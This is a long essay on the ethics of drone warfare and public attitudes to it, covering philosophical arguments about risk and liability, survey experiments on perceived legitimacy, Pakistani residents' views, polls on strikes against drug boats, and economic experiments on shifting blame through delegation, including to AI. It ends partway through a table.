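Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks that using drones can be a duty. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes his principle of unnecessary risk. It holds that, other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. The safer means must not violate justice or make the world worse.

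Suppose a commander must stop a truck bomb on its way to a market, and a piloted plane and a drone would be equally accurate. Sending the pilot would endanger her without better protecting the people in the market. Strawser's principle is hard to reject in a case like this. But the principle assumes that stopping the truck is justified, so it can't show that any particular drone strike is.

To justify killing, many philosophers look to liability in a different, moral sense, meaning that a person has done something that removes his right not to be attacked. On this view, Kahn was wrong to base the permission to kill on mutual danger. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* uses Walzer's own example to show that a threat to the killer is not enough to justify killing. In the example, a bank robber shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The guard threatened the robber, but the robber had no right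 to shoot him because he had created the danger by robbing the bank.

A killing can be justified even if the killer faces no risk. A police marksman behind thick armour may shoot a man who is about to kill a hostage, even though the man can't hurt the marksman. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, so a drone crew in Nevada could also claim to be defending others. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) adds that people's intuitions about risk seem to depend on the cause. Commanders seem to have a duty to keep soldiers out of unnecessary danger, but the duty looks much weaker if the soldiers are fighting for an unjust aim. Perhaps neither distance nor safety is right or wrong in itself.

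A more practical reply is that drones differ little from artillery or high-altitude bombing, which Olsthoorn reports is the dominant view in the military. According to Kaempf, British-led troops with Maxim guns killed 11,000 Sudanese fighters at the battle of Omdurman in 1898 and lost 48 of their own. If such one-sided battles were legitimate, it is hard to see why removing the remaining risk to soldiers would make the killing illegitimate.

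Omdurman is an awkward precedent, though, because the lack of a moral objection at the time proves very little. Kaempf points out that Europeans did not then apply their rules of war to people they considered savages. Kahn can also accept the comparison, since he was writing about riskless warfare in general, not just drones. The precedents are a better reply to people who think drones are uniquely wrong.

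The liability argument is the strongest of these replies, but if a target's own conduct is what justifies killing him, the attacker needs good evidence of that conduct. The United States has carried out signature strikes, attacks on groups whose behaviour looks suspicious but whose members the attackers may not be able to identify. These strikes are hard to defend on this view, whether or not a pilot is in danger. Kahn and his critics disagree about why a soldier may kill, but both have reason to demand evidence about each target before a drone crew fires.

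### Walzer on risk as a sign of care

Walzer doesn't think that a killer's risk makes killing just. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whether an assassination is just depends on whether the assassin is willing to die. Walzer objects that suicide bombers are willing to die too. He holds drones to the same standards as a sniper's rifle and defends their use against known enemies under strict limits.

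But Walzer does value risk as evidence of soldiers' intentions. His earlier book *Just and Unjust Wars* argued that soldiers must try to protect civilians even at some risk to themselves, and that accepting this risk is a sign that they mean to protect them. This is much like the reasoning about costly signals. Olsthoorn objects that it puts visible signs of good intentions ahead of what happens to civilians. A drone can fly lower and slower than a piloted plane and send back detailed pictures, so it may endanger fewer bystanders. Sending a pilot to prove good faith could then kill more civilians.

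He worries that drones are too easy to use. "The easiness of fighting with drones should make us uneasy," he writes, because people who can kill at so little risk to themselves are tempted to relax the rules. As an example of earlier caution, he cites the Clinton administration, which found Osama bin Laden's camp in Afghanistan after the attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000, saw children's swings in the surveillance photographs, and did not attack. By contrast, the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants. This made it easier to call a strike proportionate, because the deaths of men nearby no longer counted as civilian deaths.

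In 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside conventional war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent estimates for Pakistan alone ranged from 150 to 900. Walzer thinks the government probably understated the deaths, and he wants public criteria for choosing targets, regular review by people independent of the president and the CIA, and known officials who answer for strikes that go badly wrong. None of these proposals would put a drone crew in danger, but he does insist that intelligence agents accept risk when a safe strike on the right person depends on it.

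### Whether cheap force means more force

A government could have good grounds for every strike it has made and still be more likely to make an unjustified one in future because strikes carry so little risk for its own side. This is a claim about political behaviour, and it can be true even if Kahn is wrong about the right to kill. Kant reasoned similarly about monarchs who lose nothing by going to war. Walzer notes that a president can order drone strikes in secret, without congressional approval and without asking any citizen to risk their life, so people have one less reason to oppose them. A government may also count more people as enemies once it can reach them. American officials tried to add drug dealers in Afghanistan to the target list because the Taliban profited from the trade, and NATO allies apparently blocked the attempt.

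Using force more often would not always be worse. Enemark points out that drones could quickly reach civilians facing a massacre, and the United States sent armed Predators to Libya in 2011 as part of a mission to protect civilians. Anyone who says drones make force too easy needs some idea of how much force would be right.

The number of strikes doesn't show whether drones increased the use of force, because nobody knows what the government would have done without drones. Some strikes presumably replaced bombing by piloted planes or commando raids. Others took place where the alternative was to do nothing, and Olsthoorn notes that in those cases drones add to civilian deaths even if they are more accurate than other weapons.

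Research on leaders' choices gives the claim only qualified support. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017), by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, links presidents' choices about unmanned weapons to their personal attitudes to risk. If this is right, drones could make one president more willing to use force but not another. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) used war games to study what happens after a crisis has begun. Players retaliated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed plane. Force that puts no crew at risk might therefore start more confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate.

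This finding fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said it would have made a big difference if there had been a person on board, but he also cited the number of Iranians the strike might have killed.

In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that a threat can also be credible because it is cheap to carry out. The usual theory holds that governments show resolve through costly signals, such as sending troops. Suppose a government gains 5 from each month of air strikes, and that piloted planes cost it 8 a month in losses and political trouble while drones cost it 1. Its enemy has good reason to doubt a threat to continue the strikes for years with piloted planes, but not with drones. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers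 and found that costly signals were less convincing than the theory assumes.

If Zegart is right, drones could sometimes reduce violence, because enemies may give in to a threat they believe before anyone carries it out. But a government willing to spend a small amount each month on drones hasn't shown that it would spend eight times as much, and an enemy who can survive the drones may decide that nothing worse is coming. A credible threat also doesn't give a government the right to make it. People may obey a government because they are sure it will strike, and still think it has no right to decide who should die.

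### The medal for drone crews

In February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary achievements that directly affected combat, wherever the person was. Drone crews and cyber warfare specialists were the obvious candidates. The medal ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for heroism in combat, and the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed by an enemy.

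Veterans' groups and members of Congress protested. Many said that drone crews deserved recognition, but not a medal that outranked those for people who had been wounded or risked their lives. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, who had been wounded in Vietnam, ordered a review and cancelled the medal in April, before anyone had received it. He replaced it with a small device that could be attached to existing medals.

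The dispute is good evidence that many soldiers and veterans rank danger above effectiveness when they award honour. It does little to show that they agree with Kahn, since someone can think a drone crew had the right to fire and still deny that firing took courage. Olsthoorn's account of military opinion suggests that this combination of views is common. He also warns against calling the work riskless in every sense, because drone crews can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or seen something that violates one's own values. A former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British drone teams found that they could be more emotionally involved than the crew of a fast jet flying low over the same target. The medal's critics, however, were judging by the danger of being killed by an enemy, which those drone crews did not face.

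## How publics have judged drone strikes

American polls don't suggest that people think less of drone strikes than of other attacks, though they should if most of them agreed with Kahn that killing without risk needs a special justification. CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) cites a Gallup poll from February 2013 in which 65 per cent of Americans agreed with their government's use of the strikes. But such a poll measures approval, and someone can approve of a strike because it is useful without having a view on who has the right to order it. A few researchers have therefore asked about legitimacy directly.

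### An experiment on moral legitimacy

For *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, ran a survey experiment with 555 Americans. He recruited them in March 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read about a fictional Country A that used a drone to kill a terrorist in Country B who had been planning to attack Country A. The strike also killed one civilian.

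A control group read little more than this. Four other groups also learned how Country A used drones and who approved its strikes. In the "tactical" versions, Country A used drones only as a battlefield tactic, had few of them, kept none at bases around the world and preferred raids. In the "strategic" versions, drones were central to national policy, and Country A had more of them than any other country, based them around the world and preferred them to raids. In both types of version, Country A either let its allies approve each strike or acted alone.

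Respondents rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.2. The table gives each group's difference from the control group in points, after adjusting for respondents' characteristics and attitudes.

| How Country A uses drones | Allies approve the strike | It acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tactically | +1.11 | +0.13 |
| Strategically | +0.27 | −0.11 |

Only the 1.11 is statistically significant. Allied approval therefore raised ratings of a country that used drones tactically by nearly a point. A respondent's general attitude to force mattered more. Ratings were 1.15 points higher for each step up a five-point scale of agreement that military force has a role in world affairs, whichever version the respondent had read.

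Lushenko also asked people to write down what they had considered. The four groups had between 92 and 120 members each, and an average of eight people per group mentioned soldiers' courage. Far more mentioned keeping soldiers safe or protecting civilians. Lushenko concludes that experts who criticise drones for requiring no courage are relying on anecdote or intuition. The veterans who objected to the drone medal clearly cared about courage, but they were judging who deserved an honour.

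This is good evidence that courage is not the first thing Americans think of when they judge a drone strike. It's weaker evidence about whether the attackers' risk matters, because Lushenko did not directly vary that risk. The same crewless aircraft fired in every version, and no version described the danger to anyone on Country A's side. People might have mentioned courage more often if some had read about a pilot who could be shot down. However, many people brought up soldiers' safety even though the scenarios didn't mention that either. They seem to have thought of risk to soldiers as something to avoid.

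The tactical versions hinted at risk, since a country that prefers raids must often put its soldiers in danger. If respondents were rewarding that risk, they should have rated the tactical country higher even when it acted alone, but its rating was almost the same as the control group's.

### Americans and the French

In a larger experiment, Lushenko and Shyam Raman put similar scenarios to 914 Americans and 909 French people. They also varied whether the strike killed a civilian, which made eight versions and a control. Brookings' *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?* (2022) reports that Americans rated strategic strikes as the most legitimate. They preferred strikes to have other countries' approval if a civilian died, but had no preference otherwise. The French rated tactical strikes with other countries' approval highest, whether or not a civilian died.

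The American result conflicts with the earlier one, in which the tactical strike with allied approval did best. The two experiments agree about approval, because a civilian died in every version of the first. They disagree about whether Americans prefer tactical or strategic strikes, probably in large part because they described the strategic country differently. In the first experiment, it had the world's largest drone fleet and bases everywhere, which may have sounded overbearing. In the second, its leaders often used drones for targeted killing in support of national objectives, "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty of other states". Some Americans may have read that as a government putting its own citizens' security first.

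Chance may also have contributed, because each version in the larger experiment had only about 100 American readers. If their answers varied as much as those in the first experiment, two groups could easily differ by six-tenths of a point by chance. So neither result reliably shows which use of drones Americans prefer. The finding about approval after a civilian death is firmer because it appeared twice.

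The American and French publics each preferred something close to their own country's practice. The United States had used drones strategically in Pakistan, while France used them in Mali alongside its troops and a UN peacekeeping mission. The scenarios didn't name either country, so simple national loyalty doesn't explain the preference. People may come to accept the way of fighting they hear defended at home, in which case the policy they are judging has partly shaped their ratings.

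### Why approval by others helps

UN approval also raises support for drone strikes and their perceived legitimacy in both France and the United States, according to Brookings. The effect extends beyond drones and Western publics. In a survey experiment in Brazil and China, UN approval raised support for using force more than learning that the target country was not a democracy did.

Allied approval limits the attacking government's freedom, but nobody in that government loses money or safety. It works more like accountability in Bovens's sense, except that the government must show its evidence before the decision, to allies who can question it and refuse approval. Lushenko's scenarios described allies who could verify the intelligence, confirm the target's location and enforce measures to protect civilians. Respondents may therefore have valued the extra checking rather than the approval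 itself. An experiment could separate the two by describing allies who approve every strike without looking at the evidence.

Approval may also affect blame. Respondents held Country A nearly half a point more responsible for the civilian's death when it acted alone. Lushenko writes that the public can absolve a country that strikes tactically with allied approval. This overstates his evidence, which is that respondents blamed such a country about as much as the control group blamed Country A, and the control group had no reason to think Country A innocent.

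Approval doesn't guarantee that a strike is right either. Brookings mentions a French strike in Mali in January 2021 that, according to the UN, killed 19 civilians. France's mission there had the kind of international backing that raises ratings in these experiments.

### What the ratings measure

Joseph Chapa (2025), a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in philosophy, reviewed Lushenko and Raman's book *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*. He praises its comparison of French and American opinion but doubts that the survey measured legitimacy. He argues that legitimacy belongs to institutions and processes, whereas single acts are right or wrong. Someone can think a government has the right to use drones but was wrong to fire on a particular house. Lushenko and Raman told respondents that legitimacy meant how right or wrong the strike seemed to them, so the ratings are moral judgments of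 one act.

Chapa is right about this, and his objection also applies to the earlier experiment, where Lushenko told people that moral legitimacy "relates to right or wrong behavior". Perceived legitimacy also includes a sense that one ought to obey, and none of the drone surveys asked about that. Their respondents mostly lived in the countries that own the drones, so the strikes would never fall on them.

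Chapa also finds the line between tactical and strategic strikes unworkable. In October 2016 an American drone killed a senior al-Qaeda leader in Afghanistan. The strike wasn't tactical as Lushenko and Raman define it, because the attackers had planned it carefully and weren't supporting ground troops. It wasn't strategic either, because Afghanistan was a declared war zone. Chapa counts 90 strikes with a known purpose in Afghanistan between 2015 and 2020, and about a third of them fit neither category.

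He thinks the phrase about eroding sovereignty implied that strategic strikes were wrong. It may well have lowered the French ratings of those strikes. But it can't explain why Americans rated them highest, since such a phrase should have lowered their ratings.

His most important question is "compared to what?" Respondents never read about the same attack by a piloted aircraft, which is the comparison that matters for judging whether the crew's safety affects legitimacy. Without the word "drone", the survey's scenarios could also describe attacks like the 2006 strike in which American F-16s killed the insurgent leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in Iraq. The ratings may therefore reflect what people think of air strikes in general.

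Lushenko (2023), in *Drone Strike*, defends asking about legitimacy as well as support, because people tend not to challenge security policies they consider appropriate. He acknowledges the complaint that this kind of legitimacy is circular, since a strike is legitimate to someone just because that person thinks it is. The complaint applies to treating a high rating as a justification, but not to using ratings to find out what people believe.

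### Army chaplains

US Army chaplains advise commanders on moral questions and are trained in the ethics and law of war, so they are better prepared than most people to distinguish between a strike's legality, its morality and their own support for it. In a February 2024 survey experiment, 283 chaplains rated American drone strikes separately on each. The control group read only that the US military had used drones against terrorists abroad. The other groups read versions that varied how certain commanders had to be that no civilians would die, and whether the strikes took place in a conflict zone with UN sanction and American troops on the ground or somewhere with neither. The table shows how much the other groups' average ratings differed from the control group's.

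| Place and standard | Morally right | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| UN-sanctioned zone with US troops, near certainty of no civilian deaths | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| UN-sanctioned zone with US troops, some civilian deaths likely | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Neither UN sanction nor US troops, near certainty of no civilian deaths | −7.8% | About −20% |
| Neither UN sanction nor US troops, some civilian deaths likely | −18.2% | About −20% |

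The differences from the control group are statistically significant, except for the moral ratings in the two middle rows and the 1.8 per cent figure, which could differ by chance.

Chaplains preferred the versions with American troops on the ground, which come closest to meeting Renic's condition that the two forces endanger each other. Some mentioned the troops when they explained their answers. But those versions also had UN approval, so the experiment can't show how much the shared danger mattered. Across all the versions, the chaplains focused on civilian deaths, the law and the quality of the intelligence in their explanations. When there were no American troops, they also wrote about other countries' sovereignty and the threat to the United States. The researchers looked for references to battlefield courage too, but it wasn't a major theme.

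The chaplains gave their highest ratings for morality and legality to the strikes in the first row, yet their support for those strikes was significantly lower than either rating. The correlation between support and each rating was only about 0.5. A poll that measured only support would not have shown this difference. People can evidently think a strike is lawful and right but still not want it, perhaps because they expect it to do no good.

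### Telling people that no soldier will be at risk

The experiments that come closest to varying the attackers' risk measured support for attacks, not legitimacy. For *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke gave Americans a mock news report about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Support was higher for an attack with drones, which put no American personnel at risk, than for one with paratroopers. Walsh and Schulzke attributed the difference to the public's aversion to military casualties. However, the main drone version of their report both changed the weapon and mentioned the soldiers' safety, so either could have raised support.

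Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, separated the effect of using drones from the effect of removing risk to a country's own personnel. In 2022, they adapted the news report for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany so that each person read about an attack planned by their own country. One group read about paratroopers, another read about drones, and a third read about drones and was also told that none of their country's personnel would be at risk. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 whether the attack should go ahead and how likely it was to kill any of their own country's soldiers.

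| Version | Support for the attack | Perceived likelihood of military deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with the reminder about safety | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The reminder made people think military deaths were less likely, but it didn't significantly raise support. Replacing paratroopers with drones raised support by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Most of the rise came from Poland and one of the two Italian surveys, while German respondents showed no clear preference between drones and paratroopers.

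These results fit poorly with the idea that leaders must bear costs to be trusted, or at least with extending it to soldiers. The attack that put soldiers in danger got the least support, and reminding respondents that no soldiers would be in danger did not reduce support. But respondents may have preferred drones because they wanted to protect their own soldiers, and they could still doubt that anyone has the right to kill from safety. A paratrooper raid also differs from a drone strike in many ways besides risk. Not everybody believed the reminder, since the third group's average answer was still between "somewhat unlikely" and "neither likely nor unlikely".

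Information about the victims had a bigger effect. Two further groups read the reminder about safety, followed by a warning either that drone strikes had often killed civilians or that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed terrorists. These warnings lowered support by 0.27 and 0.23 of a standard deviation, respectively, roughly twice the effect of replacing the paratroopers with drones.

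Alparone and colleagues took the warnings from the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who had found an even clearer effect in the United States. Americans' support for drone strikes fell from about 52 per cent to between 27 and 29 per cent when her question raised harm to civilians or doubt about whether the targets were combatants. Kreps argues that ordinary polls make the strikes look more popular than they are because they don't mention harm to civilians, and that this encourages politicians to continue the strikes.

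Keeping one's own soldiers safe may do more to reduce opposition than to win support. In 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* reported that 62 per cent of Americans opposed sending ground troops. Fewer opposed air strikes on military targets or on Iranian leaders, but only about a third supported them, and many had no opinion either way.

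### People who live under the strikes

Americans and Europeans can judge drone strikes without having to fear one. People in Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border, lived through more than 420, and researchers have reached very different conclusions about what those people thought of the strikes.

A 2010 survey of 1,000 residents in 120 villages found that nine in ten opposed the American military and drone campaign in their region (The Express Tribune, *Saying 'No' to drone strikes*, 2010). In a 2011 survey by a local organisation, 63 per cent thought drone strikes were never justified. But The Quint, an Indian news site, notes that support for the strikes in 2011 was highest in North Waziristan, the district where the CIA had carried out most of its lethal strikes.

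Later interviews found much more support for the strikes. Aqil Shah (Carnegie Endowment, 2016) interviewed 147 adults from North Waziristan in 2015, and 79 per cent endorsed the strikes. Neha Ansari's *Precise and Popular* (2022) reports interviews with 116 residents from across the tribal areas, about two-thirds of whom were in favour. Contrary to her expectations, a clear majority rejected the view that drones killed more civilians than militants.

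This is probably partly because the strikes themselves changed. Ansari's interviewees told her that people had feared the early strikes, which missed targets and killed women and children. Many who had opposed the programme came to view it more favourably between 2009 and 2011, as targeting improved. From 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians, and Ansari writes that there were no reports of local civilian deaths in Pakistan after that.

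The methods also differed. The 2010 survey was much larger and covered all seven tribal districts, but it asked about drones together with the American military, so people could have said no only because they hated the idea of American soldiers in the area. Shah and Ansari chose their interviewees, who included tribal elders, journalists, lawyers and students, and Shah says that his sample is not statistically representative. He could reach them because a Pakistani army offensive against the Taliban had driven about 800,000 people from their homes. The interviewees may have felt freer to criticise the Taliban than villagers still living under it, or they may have been careful not to offend the army. The interviews show that some residents sincerely supported the strikes and had reasons to, but they can't show that most did.

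These residents' main objection was to civilian deaths. Even the programme's supporters in Ansari's account brought up a 2009 strike on a Taliban commander's funeral and a 2011 strike that killed more than 40 people at a meeting of tribal elders. They supported drones because they believed most strikes killed only militants. Drones circled above one North Waziristan resident's village for weeks, but he was not afraid of them because no militants lived there.

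None of the interviewees Ansari quotes complained that the drone crews were safe. One man from South Waziristan called the drone "a justice-delivering technology" because it made up for local people's lack of power to defend themselves against the Taliban. Kahn worried about attackers whom their victims can't threaten in return, and this man saw the Taliban as those attackers.

That doesn't prove that people living under the strikes are indifferent to the crew's safety. No researcher seems to have asked them to compare a drone with a piloted plane, and people who could be hit by a missile have more urgent worries than whether the pilot is brave.

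Sovereignty is harder to assess. Lushenko writes that Pakistan's president may have welcomed American strikes in 2004 but later withdrew his consent, and that the expansion of strikes under Obama caused public outrage. According to The Quint, Pew's national polls drew mainly on cities that the strikes didn't affect. People there had less to fear from drones or militants, and may have seen the strikes mainly as a foreign power's violation of their country. Their opposition doesn't show what people in the tribal areas thought. Still, all Pakistanis were subject to their government's decision to allow or resist the strikes, so the views of city residents also bear on its legitimacy.

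People may also disagree about a strike because they disagree about who died. Daniel Silverman's 2019 survey experiment in Pakistan investigated what shapes civilians' beliefs about violent events. A villager who knew the dead and a city resident who saw the ruins on television may have the same moral standards but different beliefs about what happened.

People who lost relatives were unlikely to get an answer from those responsible. Open Society Foundations (2014) investigated 27 strikes in Pakistan and documented credible cases of civilian harm. It found that the United States had consistently failed to account for this harm or compensate for it, and that Pakistan could be doing much more. The deciders therefore faced almost no liability to the people they harmed by mistake. The interviewees' support for accurate strikes doesn't imply that they accepted this lack of liability.

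Many writers have argued that drone strikes create more enemies than they kill. Lushenko and Raman suggest that each civilian death can produce twenty more terrorists, and that stricter American rules stopped up to 6,000 Pakistanis from joining militant groups. Chapa traced the twenty-to-one ratio to a US Army colonel's PowerPoint slide about insurgents in Afghanistan, which didn't explain how anyone had calculated it. He also quotes Shah's view that, without real data, such arguments are "mere speculation". Interviews can't settle the question, because anyone who joined the militants after a strike would be hard to find and unlikely to tell a researcher. A few recruits could do great damage even if most of their neighbours approved of the strikes.

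### Strikes on alleged drug boats

In 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. By mid-June 2026 the strikes had killed at least 208 people, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, poll results on the strikes varied widely with the wording of the questions.

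| Poll | What the question described | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Destroying boats that smuggle drugs | 71% |
| Reagan National Defense Survey | Using military force against suspected traffickers | 62% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Killing suspected traffickers without a judge or court being involved | 29% |

The first result comes from Washington Free Beacon's *Over 70 Percent of Americans Back Trump's Strikes on Drug-Smuggling Boats*, the second from Task & Purpose, and the third from Reuters' *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects* (2025). The polls took place within weeks of each other, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap. The Harvard question assumed that the boats were smuggling drugs. A question quoted in Issues & Insights' *Voters Back ‘Military Action’ Against Drug Boats, Leftist Narco Regimes* (2025) also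 mentioned that people blamed the drugs for many American deaths, and it too found majority support. The Reuters/Ipsos question described the men as suspects whose cases no court had heard.

The public didn't know whether the men were guilty. The Star's *Broad slice of Americans oppose Venezuela boat strikes, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2025) reports that experts thought the strikes might be illegal. The government had published little or no proof that the boats carried drugs, or that it needed to blow them up when it could have stopped and searched them. Many Americans seem to apply something like the standards of policing when a poll question raises the possibility that the targets are innocent. Kahn would apply the same standards, but his reason is the attackers' safety, and nothing in the polls suggests that people share that reasoning.

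Party loyalty made an even larger difference than wording. In the November poll, 58 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats supported the killings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose military strikes on alleged drug boats, poll shows*. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about the strikes again in December, the figures were 67 and 9 per cent. Many respondents were presumably judging President Trump as much as the strikes, so the polls are useful for predicting political trouble but are a poor measure of whether people think any president has the right to order such killings.

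### Weapons that choose their own targets

Drone crews are safe but still decide when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving each attack. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested what affects support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

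Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that support was higher in China than in the other three countries, but that information about the risk of error affected support similarly in all four. The type of enemy made no significant difference. This matters because most drone experiments describe terrorist targets, and critics suspect that this inflates approval.

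An earlier experiment similarly found that Americans' attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. It found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose them. Other cross-national research has found that people accept many military uses of AI and are most uneasy about fully autonomous killing.

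These experiments also measured support, so they can't show whether people think a government has the right to let a machine decide whom to kill. But if support depends mainly on how often the weapons make errors, it should grow as they become more accurate, even though the people who send them face no more risk than a drone crew and no longer make the final choice of target.

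## How delegation shifts blame, from human agents to AI

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon gives up the final choice of target but keeps the authority to send it. Deciders have long handed unpleasant choices to other people too, and Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. Delegating a harmful decision can reduce how much the people it hurts punish the decider, or how guilty he feels. It can also make the decision easier to carry out, if the delegate will do what other people would refuse to do. AI may affect these three things differently. For example, a manager who has software choose whom to dismiss might feel less guilty even if her staff blame her as much as ever.

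Most of the evidence comes from games with small sums of money, in which researchers can control who decides and measure how others respond.

### A game with someone to blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth 3 Swiss francs each. One player, called the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to two receivers. In the main version, he could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to pick one of the same two splits.

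One randomly chosen receiver could then pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the other players, divided as he liked. All receivers said in advance what they would do in each situation. In other versions, the dictator could delegate to a die instead of a person, or could not choose the unfair split himself.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
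|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the dictator could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The dictator delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the dictator's punishment by more than two-thirds and was also his most profitable choice. Two-fifths of delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or 5.93 points, after punishment. He could expect only 4.73 points from choosing the unfair split himself and 4.80 from choosing the fair one. Dictators seem to have understood this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and 17 per cent did when they could not. In a ten-round version, delegation became more common over time, while receivers went on punishing mainly the delegate.

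Delegation left the receivers no worse off. When they could punish, 39 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split if delegation was possible and 38 per cent if it was not. Delegation shifted punishment to another person, but the total punishment for an unfair split was about the same whether the dictator or his delegate had chosen it.

Unlike the second player, the die could not lose points. Receivers took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die chose the unfair split, and 4.64 from one who chose it himself in the same version of the game. The dictator still got most of the blame, but receivers punished less overall. If people see an AI system as something like the die, they will probably still mainly blame the decider who uses it. But much of the blame could shift to the AI if they see it as something like the second player, even though the AI loses nothing when it is blamed.

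### How responsibility divides

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility to explain whom the receivers punished. It gives each player a share according to how much his move raised the probability of the unfair split. Let α be the proportion of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the proportion who delegate, and β the proportion of delegates who choose the unfair split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. It becomes β if the dictator delegates, and 1 if the delegate then chooses the unfair split. As long as delegating raises the probability, the shares are

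dictator's share = (β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

delegate's share = (1 − β) / (1 − α − δβ)

In the main version α was 0.167, δ was 0.556 and β was 0.4, so the probability started at 0.389. Delegating raised it by 0.011, and the delegate's choice then raised it by 0.6. The formula therefore gives the dictator a share of 0.011 / 0.611, or about 2 per cent. Receivers aimed about 25 per cent of the two players' punishment at the dictator, so with these figures the formula understates his share.

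The formula depends on what receivers expect other players to do, which may differ from what those players actually do. A receiver who thought 70 per cent of delegates were selfish would give the dictator about a third of the responsibility. The formula also matches punishment more closely in the version where the dictator could only be fair or delegate. There it assigns him 29 per cent of the responsibility, and receivers aimed 35 per cent of the punishment at him. Across the versions, Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure explained punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

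A follow-up experiment published in 2013 is harder to reconcile with the formula. In this version of the game, delegating ruled out the fair split, and the intermediary could choose only between two unfair ones. A dictator who delegated made an unfair outcome certain, so the formula would give her all the responsibility. Receivers still punished her less than a dictator who chose an unfair split directly. They also punished the intermediary more than when the dictator chose, though he could not choose a fair split. They did not punish him more if he could only start a random draw.

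People therefore seem to blame whoever visibly makes a choice, even when every option was bad. By the same logic, a caseworker who can only decide which of two benefits to take away from a claimant may draw some of the anger that the minister who ordered the cut deserves.

### When a messenger makes things worse

Deciders can also keep a decision and have someone else announce it. *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018) tested this with 868 participants at two Spanish universities. The decision maker divided €20 either fairly or unfairly, in the same proportions as in the Zurich game. Depending on the version, she announced the result herself, had to let a spokesperson announce it, or could choose between the two. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two ready-made messages, expressing either emotional regret or a rational need for the money. Each receiver could then pay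 €1 to take up to €3.50 each from the decision maker and the spokesperson.

When a spokesperson announced an unfair split, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced it. The messenger's identity made no difference once Garofalo and Rott controlled for the message. But spokespeople were more likely than decision makers to express regret, and receivers punished messages expressing regret more than messages citing need. In versions where receivers had to take the same amount from both people, so that neither could shift blame to the other, punishment did not depend on who delivered the message or what it said. Garofalo and Rott conclude that receivers saw the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

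The result suggests that blame shifts to an AI only when the AI makes the decision, or appears to. If an office's managers decide to cut a service and have a chatbot express sorrow about it, the case is closer to the Spanish experiment than to the Zurich one. The result doesn't show that every apology backfires. The message about need also suggested that the receiver would have done the same, which may have softened the reaction to it.

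### Do people punish less when a machine fails?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. At a German university, 149 participants each tried to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine if a third person received a bonus. Some could delegate to another participant and others to an algorithm, which the researchers had made exactly as accurate as the people in the room. The third person could raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to €4.

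| Outcome and type of delegate available | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, human delegate | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Bad outcome, machine delegate | 8.53 | 12.96 |
| Good outcome, human delegate | 20.28 | 20.94 |
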